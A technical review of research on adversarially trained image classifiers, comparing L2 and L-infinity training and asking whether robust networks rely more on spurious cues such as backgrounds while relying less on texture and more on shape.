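Because the adversarial loss is convex in the weights, one can find the true minimum. For L2 attacks, the best weights have the form

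θ = (Σ + γI)⁻¹ Σθ*

where Σ holds the variances and covariances of the features, I is the identity matrix and γ is a positive number that depends on the budget. Ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the ordinary loss, has solutions of the same form. In the example, the best weights at ε = 0.1 are about 0.95 on the core feature and 0.05 on the spurious one. At ε = 1 they are 0.44 and 0.31, with an adversarial loss of 0.68.

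The weight on the spurious feature grows because the core and spurious features rarely differ by much. To rely on one and ignore the other, a model needs a substantial weight on their difference, C − S. That difference has a variance of only 0.2, so using it improves ordinary predictions very little, but the L2 penalty on its weight is as large as for any other direction. As the perturbation budget grows, the weight on the difference therefore shrinks to near zero long before the weight on the average of C and S does.

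Under L-infinity, the best model at ε = 1 puts about 0.47 on the core feature and exactly zero on the spurious one. This resembles the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and tends to set many to zero. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial training with the Lasso and ridge regression on medical records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables each. As they raised the budget, the weights from L-infinity training followed almost the same path as those from the Lasso, and the weights from L2 training closely resembled those from ridge regression. However, a large enough L2 budget makes every weight exactly zero, which ridge regression never does.

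Neural networks appear to behave similarly. Duan, Chen and colleagues report in *Inequality phenomenon in l∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats* that a few features dominate the predictions of networks trained against L-infinity attacks. A sparse model can still rely on shortcuts. If one of its few remaining features is spurious, the model may depend on it heavily.

Relying on S increases the error when its correlation with C weakens or reverses. With the best L2 weights at ε = 1, the ordinary squared error is 0.11 if the correlation stays at 0.9, 0.42 if it drops to zero, and 0.73 if it reverses to −0.9. In all three cases, the L-infinity weights give an error of about 0.30 and ordinary training gives 0.01. Both kinds of adversarial training therefore make the model much less accurate in this example, but only the L2 model is sensitive to the change in correlation.

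### Spurious features with a larger scale

The advantage of L-infinity disappears when the spurious feature is larger in scale than the core one. Suppose the spurious feature is 3S instead of S. A weight of 0.17 on it has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 on S, and an attacker must make a change three times as large to disguise it. A model that makes the same predictions as the even split then has absolute weights that sum to 0.67, compared with 1 for the core-only model. At ε = 1 under L-infinity, its loss is 0.77, compared with 1.17 for the core-only model.

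The Lasso-like penalty determines the smallest scale at which this begins. The penalty per unit of weight is the same for both features, so the model first puts weight on the one whose covariance with the remaining error is larger. With a correlation of 0.9 and a scale of s, the spurious feature's covariance is 0.9s times that of the core feature. It therefore receives some weight once s exceeds 1/0.9, or about 1.11, unless the budget is so large that the best model ignores both features.

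In images, a cue's scale depends on both its contrast and the attack norm. The L2 size of a uniform change grows with the square root of the area it covers, while its L-infinity size stays the same. For the same change per pixel, disguising a background nine times as large as the bird in front of it therefore takes three times the L2 budget needed to disguise the bird. If this simplified account carries over to networks, L2 training should encourage reliance on backgrounds more than L-infinity training does, in addition to any effect from the spreading of weights.

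### Simulations with five features

Moayeri and colleagues minimised the adversarial loss numerically for a model with two core and three spurious features. A parameter η set the strength of the correlation between the two groups. They measured reliance as the share of the squared weights that lies on spurious features:

Σ θᵢ² over spurious features ÷ Σ θᵢ² over all features

Under L1 and L2 attacks, this share grew with the budget. Under L-infinity attacks, it grew with the budget only when the spurious features were multiplied by a scaling factor, and it then grew with the factor as well.

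Further simulations varied the number of features. With a large L1 budget, the share levelled off at the fraction of features that are spurious (60% if three out of five are). The L1 penalty depends only on the largest weight, so the model can raise all the other weights to match it without increasing the penalty, and it ends up treating every feature alike. Under L2, adding more spurious features also raised the share.

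They then tested what happens when the correlations break. They adversarially trained two models, one with access to only the core features and one with access to all features. After training, they added random noise to the matrix that generates the spurious features, which changed how these features relate to the core ones. Before the change, either model could have the lower loss, depending on the settings. As the noise increased, the model with access to all features was consistently more vulnerable.

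For the L-infinity version of this test, Moayeri and colleagues set the scale of the spurious features to 3. With η = 0.25, which makes each core feature's correlation with each spurious one about 0.32, the covariance argument gives a threshold of about 2.8. A weakly correlated spurious feature therefore has to be much larger than the core features before L-infinity training uses it. The harm in this test depends on the scale they chose, and there is no simple way to determine the corresponding number for the background of a photograph.

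### Limits of the linear model

Moayeri and colleagues note two limits of their analysis. It assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which suits a background or a second object in the scene but not the colour of the object itself. Their theorem also concerns the expected loss over the whole population, not the loss on a finite training set.

The effect of adversarial training can depend considerably on the amount of data. Javanmard and colleagues found that L2 adversarial training improves ordinary prediction error when there are fewer examples than parameters and hurts it when data are plentiful. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that with more features than examples, every budget up to a threshold gives the same solution, which is the weights of smallest dual norm that fit the training data perfectly. For an L2 budget, ridge regression approaches the same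 solution as its penalty shrinks to zero. In this regime, raising an L2 budget below the threshold would not increase reliance on spurious features, because the solution stays the same.

The Gaussian assumption matters less, because its only role is to justify replacing E|e| with c₁σ. Ribeiro and colleagues derive the term ε·‖θ‖q for any dataset. They also extend it to classification with labels of +1 or −1, where the attack reduces the margin y·⟨x, θ⟩ by exactly ε·‖θ‖q, so the same incentive to spread weight under L2 applies to linear classifiers.

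A more serious limit on the comparison with standard models is that, in this regression, ordinary training with unlimited data recovers θ* exactly and puts no weight on spurious features. Adversarial training can then only increase reliance on them or leave it at zero. Standard image classifiers do use backgrounds, as the Waterbirds results show, so adversarial training could reduce their reliance. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that L-infinity training seemed to do this in some wide networks, lowering reliance on spurious features below that of the standard network, and that their theory does not explain it.

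### When L-infinity perturbations reduce reliance

Wang and colleagues study a setting in which the standard model already relies on a spurious feature. They build on a model of clean data from *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024), in which each example has a label of +1 or −1, a core feature and a spurious feature. The core feature is centred on μ₁ for one label and −μ₁ for the other, with Gaussian noise. The spurious feature is centred on μ₂ or −μ₂, and the sign of its centre matches the label in a fraction ζ of the training data. Because the core feature is noisy, even the best linear classifier for the training data gives some weight to the spurious feature when ζ is above one half.

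Two quantities drive the results. Correlation strength is ζ, which ranges from 0.5 for a useless cue to 1 for a perfect one. Feature separability measures how easily a classifier can tell a feature's two clusters apart:

mᵢ = μᵢᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ μᵢ

where Σᵢ describes the noise. For a feature that is a single number, this is the squared distance from the midpoint to a cluster's centre, divided by the variance within the cluster.

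Ordinary adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change whenever the weights do. Wang and colleagues instead train a classifier on clean data, use its gradients to perturb every training example once, and train a second classifier on the perturbed examples. They then compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature matches the label half the time.

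Their solution is easiest to follow when each feature is a single number with a variance of 1. The first classifier's weights are in the proportion μ₁ to τμ₂, where τ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the correlation is stronger. An L-infinity attack shifts both features by ε against the label, and the second classifier's weights are in the proportion

μ₁ − ε to c·μ₂ − ε

where c plays the same role as τ and is close to it for small ε. Subtracting the same amount from both weights takes a larger share of the smaller one. This is again the behaviour of the Lasso, and it favours whichever feature the first classifier already relied on more. An L2 attack shifts each feature in proportion to its weight, so the subtraction alone leaves the proportion unchanged. The attack also brings the two clusters of the core feature closer together, which makes the spurious feature more useful and raises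 c.

The next table applies this solution to four cases with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The L2 budget is √2 times as large, following the rule Wang and colleagues use to make the two budgets comparable. The last three columns give the spurious weight divided by the core weight, so lower numbers mean less reliance on the spurious feature.

| Spurious feature matches label | μ₁ (core) | μ₂ (spurious) | Clean data | L-infinity | L2 |
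|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 95% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 1.07 |

L-infinity perturbations reduce reliance on the spurious feature in the first two rows, which match the two conditions that Wang and colleagues identify. With a moderate correlation, the reduction occurs across a broad range of separabilities. With a very strong correlation, it occurs only when the core feature is easier to separate. L2 perturbations increase reliance in every row, and L-infinity perturbations also increase it when the spurious feature is strongly correlated and easier to separate.

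The benefits are small. In the first row, accuracy on the balanced test data rises from about 83.1% to 83.4%. Wang and colleagues plot their theoretical results at a perturbation budget ten times smaller.

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with two features, using a linear classifier throughout. The two-stage experiments and those with standard adversarial training largely matched the predictions. A few L2 settings also showed gains, but neighbouring settings did not, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to noise. One printed formula, for accuracy on each group after perturbation, lacks a factor of one half and could give accuracies above 100%. The general expression in its proof has the right factor, and the agreement with the experiments suggests that the error did not distort the overall pattern.

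Their theoretical plots confound separability with scale. Every feature has a variance of 1, so a more separable feature also has clusters that are further apart and take a larger change to disguise. The finding that L-infinity perturbations favour the more separable feature may therefore be much the same effect as the scale condition of Moayeri and colleagues. Varying the noise and the distance between clusters independently would show which of them matters.

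Wang and colleagues did not test real images, because they know of no easy way to measure or adjust feature separability in them. Their conditions might explain why L-infinity training seemed to help in the wide networks, but nobody has checked whether the core features in those tests were easier to separate or the correlations were only moderate.

### A colour cue planted in CIFAR-10

The linear results imply that a spurious feature can help a model withstand attacks if the attacker cannot easily remove it. Moayeri and colleagues tested this with an artificial colour cue. They tinted each CIFAR-10 image by raising either all its red values or all its green values by 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Red was paired with the first five classes and green with the other five. The share of images with the colour paired with their class ranged from 50%, where the colour carried no information about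 the class, to 95%.

They trained ResNet-18s from scratch on these images for 20 epochs without adversarial training, then attacked them on test images with the same colour correlation. A stronger correlation improved accuracy on unaltered images, as expected from a cue that narrows ten classes to five. It improved accuracy under attack even more, with a gap between the strongest and weakest correlations up to four times as large as on unaltered images.

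This is plausible because the cue is large. Raising one colour channel by 0.25 in all 1,024 pixels changes the image by 8 in L2 norm. To turn a red-shifted image into a green-shifted one, an attacker needs an L-infinity budget of 0.25, about eight times the typical CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Images with very bright pixels need slightly less, because values cannot exceed 1. A small perturbation can make a network confuse a cat with a deer when both have a red tint, but it can't remove the tint. If the network relies on the tint, the attacker therefore has fewer wrong classes to aim for.

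The same thing happened when Moayeri and colleagues brightened the images from one half of the classes and darkened those from the other half. It also happened with natural backgrounds. They fine-tuned ImageNet networks, most of them adversarially trained, on two versions of a nine-class dataset. One version gave each object a background from another image of the same class, and the other gave it a random background. Each network was more accurate when backgrounds matched the classes, and in nearly every case the advantage was larger under attack.

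In all these tests the spurious correlation still held at test time, so relying more on the shortcut could raise accuracy under attack. The experiments contradict the claim that spurious features in general cause adversarial vulnerability, although some spurious features, such as the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues, clearly do.

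## Which image cues robust ImageNet models rely on

Tests on photographs mostly agree with the linear theory. Networks trained against L2 attacks depend more on backgrounds than standard networks do, while L-infinity training has a weaker and less consistent effect. The same robust networks also rely less on texture and more on shape, as people do. Greater reliance on shape is compatible with greater reliance on backgrounds, because backgrounds also contain coarse shapes and broad colours.

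### Adding noise to the object or to its background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, measured how much networks rely on backgrounds using their RIVAL10 dataset, which contains about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, such as bird, ship and truck. Paid workers outlined the object in each photograph so the researchers could alter the object and its surroundings separately. The researchers added random noise to one region at a time, at seven strengths, and measured each network's accuracy. If noise in the background greatly reduces a network's accuracy, the network was presumably using the background.

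The test gives two accuracies: a_fg with noise on the object (the foreground) and a_bg with noise on the background. The gap between them is hard to compare across networks, because a network that copes with almost any noise, or with almost none, has little room for a gap. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest gap possible at the same average accuracy ā:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

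Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean that the object matters more relative to the background. Suppose a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object. The average is 70%, which allows a gap of at most 60 points (100% and 40%), so the RFS is 20/60, or 0.33. Scores of 60% and 40% have the same 20-point gap, but their average of 50% allows a gap of up to 100 points, so the RFS is 0.20.

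The researchers froze each pretrained network and trained a new final layer on RIVAL10. Robust ResNets with an L2 budget of 3 had the lowest RFS of all the groups compared, far below standard ResNets. The robust ResNet-50 had still learned the task, classifying 93.8% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 99.1% for the standard one. When the researchers painted the backgrounds grey instead of adding noise, robust ResNets again had one of the two largest drops in accuracy, along with SimCLR, a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels.

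Adding equal noise to every pixel changes a larger region more in total, which could bias the comparison. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues repeated the test with noise of the same L2 norm in both regions and found nearly identical trends.

A harder problem is that noise beside a bird can spoil the features of the bird itself, because a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels. The noise was also strong, with L2 norms from 25 to 200 in the repeated test, compared with a training budget of 3. A network could therefore lose accuracy without having used the background. Adversarial training might make networks easier to disturb in this way, which would distort the comparison. Gavrikov and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers accuracy on images with uniform noise, though ResNets suffered only minor losses across their tests.

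Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction, make robust networks look more focused on objects than other tests do. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) found that the maps of adversarially trained networks were sparse and followed the contours of objects, while those of standard networks were noisier. On RIVAL10, the maps of robust ResNets also matched the objects well, even though these networks had low RFS. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues conclude that saliency maps alone can give an incomplete account of what a network is sensitive to. Counting a network's errors after changing the background provides more direct evidence.

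### Twenty robust ResNets

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi extended this work to the twenty robust networks in their study of distributional robustness. The networks are ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s released by Salman and colleagues, with five perturbation budgets for each norm. The table gives the networks' ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| L2 budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | L-infinity budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
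|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 69.79 | 75.80 | 0 (standard) | 69.79 | 75.80 |
| 0.25 | 67.43 | 74.14 | 0.5/255 | 66.13 | 73.73 |
| 0.5 | 65.49 | 73.16 | 1/255 | 63.46 | 72.05 |
| 1 | 62.32 | 70.43 | 2/255 | 59.63 | 69.10 |
| 3 | 53.12 | 62.83 | 4/255 | 52.49 | 63.86 |
| 5 | 45.59 | 56.13 | 8/255 | 42.11 | 54.53 |

The smallest L2 budget in the background tests is 0.25. The tests therefore leave out the robust networks that someone with a fine-grained task is most likely to choose, since smaller budgets worked best on Birdsnap, Pets and several other full-resolution datasets.

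On RIVAL10, RFS fell as the L2 budget grew, and L-infinity training also lowered it. The earlier study found that the budget made little difference, but it lists only two L2 budgets, 1 and 3, which is a weak test for a trend.

The researchers then ran a similar noise test on Salient ImageNet-1M, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its masks, which mark the regions containing core features, come from a partly automated process in which people judged whether the pattern that activates a given neuron is core or spurious for a class. The test's score, relative core sensitivity, works like RFS but needs no new final layer, because the networks perform the task they were trained for. Relative core sensitivity fell as the L2 budget grew, but L-infinity training did not consistently lower it.

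Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi suggest that the number of classes explains why L-infinity training lowered one score and not the other. An attacker has to change a background a lot to make it suggest another of ten classes, but only a little when there are a thousand, because some other class usually has a similar background. In their linear theory, L-infinity training increases reliance on spurious features only when those features are hard to disguise. The explanation is plausible, but the two tests also differ in their masks and in whether the network gets a new final layer. A fairer check would merge the 1,000 classes into a few broad groups and repeat the test on the same images.

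### Swapped backgrounds in ImageNet-9

ImageNet-9 is the nine-class dataset from the attack experiments, with each object pasted onto a background from another image of its class (MIXED-SAME) or from a random image (MIXED-RAND). The background gap is how much accuracy a network loses from MIXED-SAME to MIXED-RAND, where the background no longer predicts the class.

Nine of the ten L2 networks had a larger background gap than the standard network of the same architecture, as did five of the ten L-infinity networks. The relative loss was also larger for the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 5, which lost 18.9% of its MIXED-SAME accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

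The count of nine out of ten is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the robust networks of one architecture are compared with the same standard baseline. An unusually small gap in that baseline would affect every one of those comparisons. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi report that the gap grew almost steadily with the budget, which is more convincing because this trend does not depend on the baseline.

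Only one L2 network was an exception, so at least one of the two trained at ε = 0.25 already had a larger gap than its standard counterpart. Spread evenly over the image, that budget changes each colour value by about a sixth of a step on the 0–255 scale. Each budget had only one training run, so a difference at a budget this small could be due to chance.

The result extends to other architectures. For WRN-50-2, the gap at an L2 budget of 5 was 50% larger than for the standard network, though it shrank in some other cases. Five more architectures, from the small ShuffleNet to DenseNet-161, gave similar results at an L2 budget of 3.

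Pasted objects have hard edges and the wrong lighting, unlike objects in natural photographs. Both versions of ImageNet-9 share this defect, so most of its effect should cancel when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. Some of it may remain, because a background from the same class is more likely to match the object in colour and brightness, which makes the pasted edge fainter. The tests below show that robust networks rely more on outlines, so conspicuous false edges might lower their accuracy more and inflate the gap somewhat. However, the noise tests involve no pasting, and for L2 training they agree with the result.

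### Corrupted images and photographs taken at home

ImageNet-C and ObjectNet provide evidence from images without pasted objects. Robust networks lost more accuracy on ObjectNet's photographs of household objects than their ImageNet accuracy predicted, but not on ImageNet-C's corrupted images. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found the same pattern in WRN-50-2.

We can check the ImageNet-C part of this result against separate measurements by Gavrikov and Keuper, who tested the ResNet-50s of Salman and colleagues on 19 kinds of corruption. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent on these corruptions and on two sets of altered images relevant to texture. Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in random artistic styles, and ImageNet-R contains cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

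| L2 budget | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C ÷ ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet (16 classes) | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.81 | 40.90 | 0.54 | 34.38 | 35.76 |
| 0.25 | 74.14 | 42.02 | 0.57 | 40.88 | 38.23 |
| 0.5 | 73.17 | 40.82 | 0.56 | 43.88 | 38.94 |
| 1 | 70.42 | 38.79 | 0.55 | 44.12 | 38.95 |
| 3 | 62.83 | 34.60 | 0.55 | 41.75 | 36.99 |
| 5 | 56.14 | 30.65 | 0.55 | 39.00 | 33.09 |

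The ratio of accuracy on corrupted images to accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images stays between 0.54 and 0.57, while ordinary accuracy falls by almost 20 points. Robust networks therefore lose accuracy on corrupted images roughly in proportion to their loss on ordinary ones.

Results on ObjectNet are harder to interpret because it changes more than the background. Gavrikov and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers accuracy on rotated images, so ObjectNet's unusual rotations may account for part of the drop in accuracy. The drop alone is therefore not good evidence that robust networks rely more on backgrounds.

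### Does lower accuracy explain the background results?

Robust networks recognise objects less accurately, and this affects a comparison of background gaps in two opposite ways. When a network's accuracy is already low, it can fall less when the background changes, so the gap may understate the network's reliance on backgrounds. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi suggest this as a reason for the cases in which the gap shrank. But any network that recognises objects poorly may rely on the background instead, and this reliance would then result from low accuracy and not be specific to adversarial training.

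The pairs of L2 and L-infinity networks partially control for accuracy. In the table of ImageNet accuracies, networks in the same row are about equally accurate, and the L-infinity network is less accurate in nine of the ten pairs. Five L-infinity networks exceeded the standard background gap, compared with nine L2 networks. If low accuracy were the whole explanation, the L-infinity networks should have exceeded it at least as often. The norm therefore also seems to matter, although low accuracy could still explain part of the effect under both norms.

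A better control would be a standard network with deliberately reduced accuracy. Zhang and Zhu used one in their texture experiments, but the studies of backgrounds did not. Existing networks allow a rough version of this control, because the standard ResNet-18 and the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 1 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (69.79% and 70.43%). If the ResNet-50 had a larger background gap, low accuracy would be unlikely to explain it, though the difference in depth could still contribute.

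### Texture and shape

The evidence on texture is more favourable to robust networks. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced the standard test, which uses images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape filled with elephant skin. People call this a cat, whereas standard networks call it an elephant. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People average 96%.

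*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) tested three architectures on these images, with and without adversarial training at an L2 budget of 3. Adversarial training raised shape bias from 22% to 70% in ResNet-50, from 25% to 66% in GoogLeNet and from 26% to 65% in AlexNet.

*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) points out that this score discards a large share of the trials, those in which the network names neither the shape nor the texture. A network could therefore raise its score just by giving fewer texture answers. In the study by Chen and colleagues, however, the robust ResNet-50 also gave more correct shape answers than the standard one. Each network gave a usable answer on between 669 and 877 of the 1,200 images, so even if the standard ResNet-50 was at the top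 of this range and the robust one at the bottom, the number of correct shape answers rose from about 195 to about 470.

Chen and colleagues also removed either shape or texture from ordinary ImageNet photographs. To remove shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of square patches and shuffled the patches. To remove texture, they stylised the photographs, converted them to pure black and white, or reduced the objects to silhouettes. The table gives percentage accuracy on photographs whose originals both versions of the network classified correctly.

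| Images | AlexNet, standard | AlexNet, robust | GoogLeNet, standard | GoogLeNet, robust | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled patches | 34.59 | 16.92 | 49.74 | 31.15 | 58.04 | 34.46 |
| Stylised | 6.31 | 9.11 | 13.74 | 12.54 | 10.68 | 15.62 |
| Black and white | 20.08 | 35.25 | 43.48 | 44.55 | 16.96 | 53.89 |
| Silhouettes | 7.72 | 9.30 | 10.17 | 24.12 | 3.95 | 22.30 |
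| ImageNet-C | 35.06 | 44.94 | 58.27 | 38.76 | 56.92 | 48.80 |

Robust networks did worse than standard ones on images with shape removed, and mostly better on images with texture removed. Chen and colleagues describe the advantage on texture-free images as consistent, although the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse than the standard one on stylised images.

Restricting the test to photographs that both networks classify correctly, as a control for accuracy, favours the standard network. For ResNet-50, the restricted set contains 27,343 images, about 94% of those the robust network gets right but only 72% of those the standard network gets right. It therefore keeps the robust network's borderline successes but drops many of the standard network's harder images. The robust network leads on images without texture despite this disadvantage. Its deficits on shuffled and corrupted images are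 probably overstated, which may be why ImageNet-C looks worse for the robust ResNet-50 here than in the ratios above.

Zhang and Zhu controlled for accuracy more directly by testing each network on stylised versions of the images it had classified correctly. Among ResNet-18s trained on Caltech-256, the standard network scored 16.8% and the adversarially trained ones scored between 19.8% and 22.5%, although their accuracy on ordinary images was 4 to 18 points lower. A deliberately undertrained standard network, with 69% accuracy on ordinary images, scored only 9.8%, so low accuracy does not make a network less dependent on texture. The contrast was larger on Tiny ImageNet, where both standard networks scored about 7% and the adversarially trained ones scored 15% to 21%.

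For each norm, the smallest budget that Zhang and Zhu tried gave the best result on stylised Caltech-256. Small budgets also help the ImageNet networks. In Gavrikov and Keuper's table, accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet rises by 6.5 points at ε = 0.25, peaks at ε = 1 and then declines. The differences near the peak are uncertain because the test seems to have only 800 images (all the scores are multiples of an eighth of a point), which is too few for a two-point difference to mean much. A second standard ResNet-50 in the same study scored 37.12%, almost three points more than the one in the table. Still, the overall rise of nearly ten points is too large to dismiss as noise.

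Salman and colleagues likewise found that their robust networks beat standard ones on Stylized-ImageNet, both as pretrained and after fine-tuning on it. To test whether ignoring texture explains why robust networks transfer well, they compared them with networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which forces a network to ignore texture. The robust networks transferred better on every dataset in the comparison, so adversarial pretraining must also help in some other way.

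Relying on shape does not protect a network from shortcuts. Gavrikov and Keuper tested 48 ResNet-50s on ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that networks misclassify unusually often. Researchers often attribute these errors to spurious cues. If those cues were mainly textures, networks with a strong shape bias should do better on ImageNet-A. Only networks with a strong texture bias did noticeably better, so Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the misleading cues have more to do with shape. Of the 48 networks, those with a stronger shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images.

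### How a network can use less texture and more background

Texture tests compare fine detail with coarse structure, while background tests compare different parts of the image. Both the object and its background contain fine and coarse cues. For example, a ship has rivets and an outline, and the sea has ripples and a horizon. A network that stops using fine detail ignores the rivets and ripples but can still use the outline and horizon.

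A robust network could do well on stylised images by recognising the object's shape, the scene or both, because style transfer repaints the whole picture but keeps its overall layout. A stylised photograph of a ship, for example, still shows a horizon. Silhouettes are better evidence for the use of object shape because they contain no scenery. The robust ResNet-50 scored 22% on them and the standard one 4%, so the robust network gets more from the outline. But it still failed on more than three quarters of the silhouettes, so it could still rely heavily on other cues in ordinary photographs.

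Adversarial training could make a network depend more on the background even if its response to the background stayed the same. Suppose a standard network's score for the correct class consists of 4 points from the object's texture, 2 from its outline and 2 from the background, so the background supplies 25% of the score. If adversarial training cuts the texture's contribution to 1 point and raises the outline's to 3, the background supplies 2 points out of 6, or 33%. If a misleading background then gives its 2 points to a wrong class, the correct class still leads by 6 points to 2 in the standard network but by only 4 to 2 in the robust one, so a smaller additional disturbance can cause an error.

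In this example the network relies less on texture, more on shape and relatively more on the background. The linear theory describes a different process, in which adversarial training increases the weight on spurious features. Noise tests and background gaps cannot easily distinguish the two, since both make predictions more fragile when the background changes. The difference matters mainly to someone trying to fix the network, because the remedy might be to restore information about the object or to suppress information about the scene.

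Indirect evidence from inside the networks is consistent with a greater use of broad cues. Chen and colleagues found that individual neurons in robust networks more often detect simple colours and textures, and less often whole objects, even though the networks as a whole prefer shape. Backgrounds such as sea, sky or lawn provide large areas of colour. Chen and colleagues also argue that robust networks have smoother filters, which stop fine noise from passing through the early layers. They measured smoother filters in AlexNet and GoogLeNet but not in ResNet-50, whose filters were on average slightly rougher after adversarial training (19.96 against 18.35 on their scale). Most of the background tests used ResNets, so smoother filters can't be the general explanation.

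The outlines in RIVAL10 would allow a direct test. Researchers could stylise only the background of each photograph, which destroys its texture but keeps its layout, and compare the effect with that of replacing the background entirely. If robust networks rely on coarse backgrounds, stylising the background should reduce their accuracy only a little, while replacing it should reduce their accuracy a lot. The effect should also vary by class. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that networks use water and coastlines to recognise ships, and twigs and branches to recognise birds. Adversarial training should preserve a network's use of the sea better than its use of thin twigs, so it should increase reliance on the background more for ships than for birds.

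## Shortcuts in downstream tasks built on robust features

The ImageNet-based tests measure how much robust networks use backgrounds in classes close to those they were pretrained on. A downstream task can have its own shortcut, which a robust network might be more or less likely to use than a standard one. The most direct evidence comes from Moayeri and colleagues, who adapted their twenty robust ResNets to Waterbirds. Most of these networks depended more on the background than their standard counterparts did.

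### Waterbirds with a frozen network

Moayeri and colleagues froze each pretrained network and trained one linear layer to separate waterbirds from landbirds. Backgrounds match the birds in 95% of training images but only half of test images. The difference in accuracy between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds measures how much a network relies on the background.

All ten L2 networks had a larger gap than the standard network of the same architecture, as did six of the ten L-infinity networks. The gap grew almost steadily with the budget. Moayeri and colleagues plot the accuracies for each budget but do not tabulate them, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its exact size. WRN-50-2 mostly showed the same pattern, and the results for five other architectures at an L2 budget of 3 were consistent with it.

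This gap differs from worst-group accuracy because it pools the two kinds of bird. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists training groups of 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 images. It labels the largest group as waterbirds on water, but Sagawa and colleagues identify the 56 as waterbirds on land, so the 3,498 must be landbirds on land. Landbirds therefore outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. A classifier that called every bird a landbird would do equally well on both kinds of background, so it would have no gap, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. A network with weak bird features may lean towards landbirds too, which would make its gap look smaller.

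Training may also have ended well before the layer settled, which can matter a lot on Waterbirds, as Sagawa and colleagues showed with early stopping. The paper's main text gives ten epochs and its appendix gives 15, with a learning rate of 0.0001. The optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. With batches of 128 images, for example, ten epochs would be about 380 steps, which could move a weight by at most about 0.04.

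Linear layers on frozen features vary widely too. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) notes that gradient descent can find drastically different linear classifiers for Waterbirds, some with higher worst-group accuracy than others. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which refits only the last layer on Waterbirds and on the face dataset CelebA, worst-group accuracy after ordinary training ranges from 20% to 84%. (The "robust training" in its title means training for good accuracy on every group, not adversarial training.)

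Moayeri and colleagues kept the version of each layer with the highest validation accuracy. In the standard Waterbirds validation set, backgrounds match the birds only about half the time, so this choice favours layers that also work on mismatched backgrounds. It probably narrowed the gap for every network, standard or robust. The larger gaps of the L2 networks are therefore not a result of choosing layers that do well only on matching images. Repeating the experiment with fully trained layers and reporting all four group accuracies would make the finding much firmer.

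### Lost detail as a possible explanation

This result may have the same cause as the poor performance of large budgets on fine-grained tasks. As with texture, a robust network may get less from the bird's fine detail, while the coarse background stays as usable as before. A new linear layer trained on these features would then put more weight on the background. This explanation is inferred from separate experiments, and nobody appears to have tested it directly.

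A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's class scores on Waterbirds are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. Suppose, then, that the frozen network supplies one number for the bird and one for the background, each with a noise variance of 1. The background number averages +1 or −1, depending on the scene. The bird number averages +1.5 or −1.5 in a standard network, but only +1 or −1 in a robust one that has lost some detail. If the background matches the bird in 95% of training images, the accuracies in per cent are:

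| Bird signal | Final layer | Background weight ÷ bird weight | Matching background | Mismatched background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | best for training data | 0.47 | 96.3 | 82.4 |
| 1 | same weights as above | 0.47 | 90.8 | 68.4 |
| 1 | refitted to training data | 0.76 | 91.9 | 57.6 |

The background signal is the same in all three rows, but the gap grows from about 14 points to 22 and then 34. The weaker bird signal causes the first increase. The second comes from refitting the layer, which lowers accuracy on mismatched backgrounds by eleven points and raises it by half a point on data that resemble the training set.

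Salman and colleagues' transfer results give this explanation some support. With frozen features, the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 5 keeps 64% of the standard network's accuracy at recognising bird species (Birdsnap), but 86% at recognising scenes (SUN397). It seems to lose more information about birds than about places.

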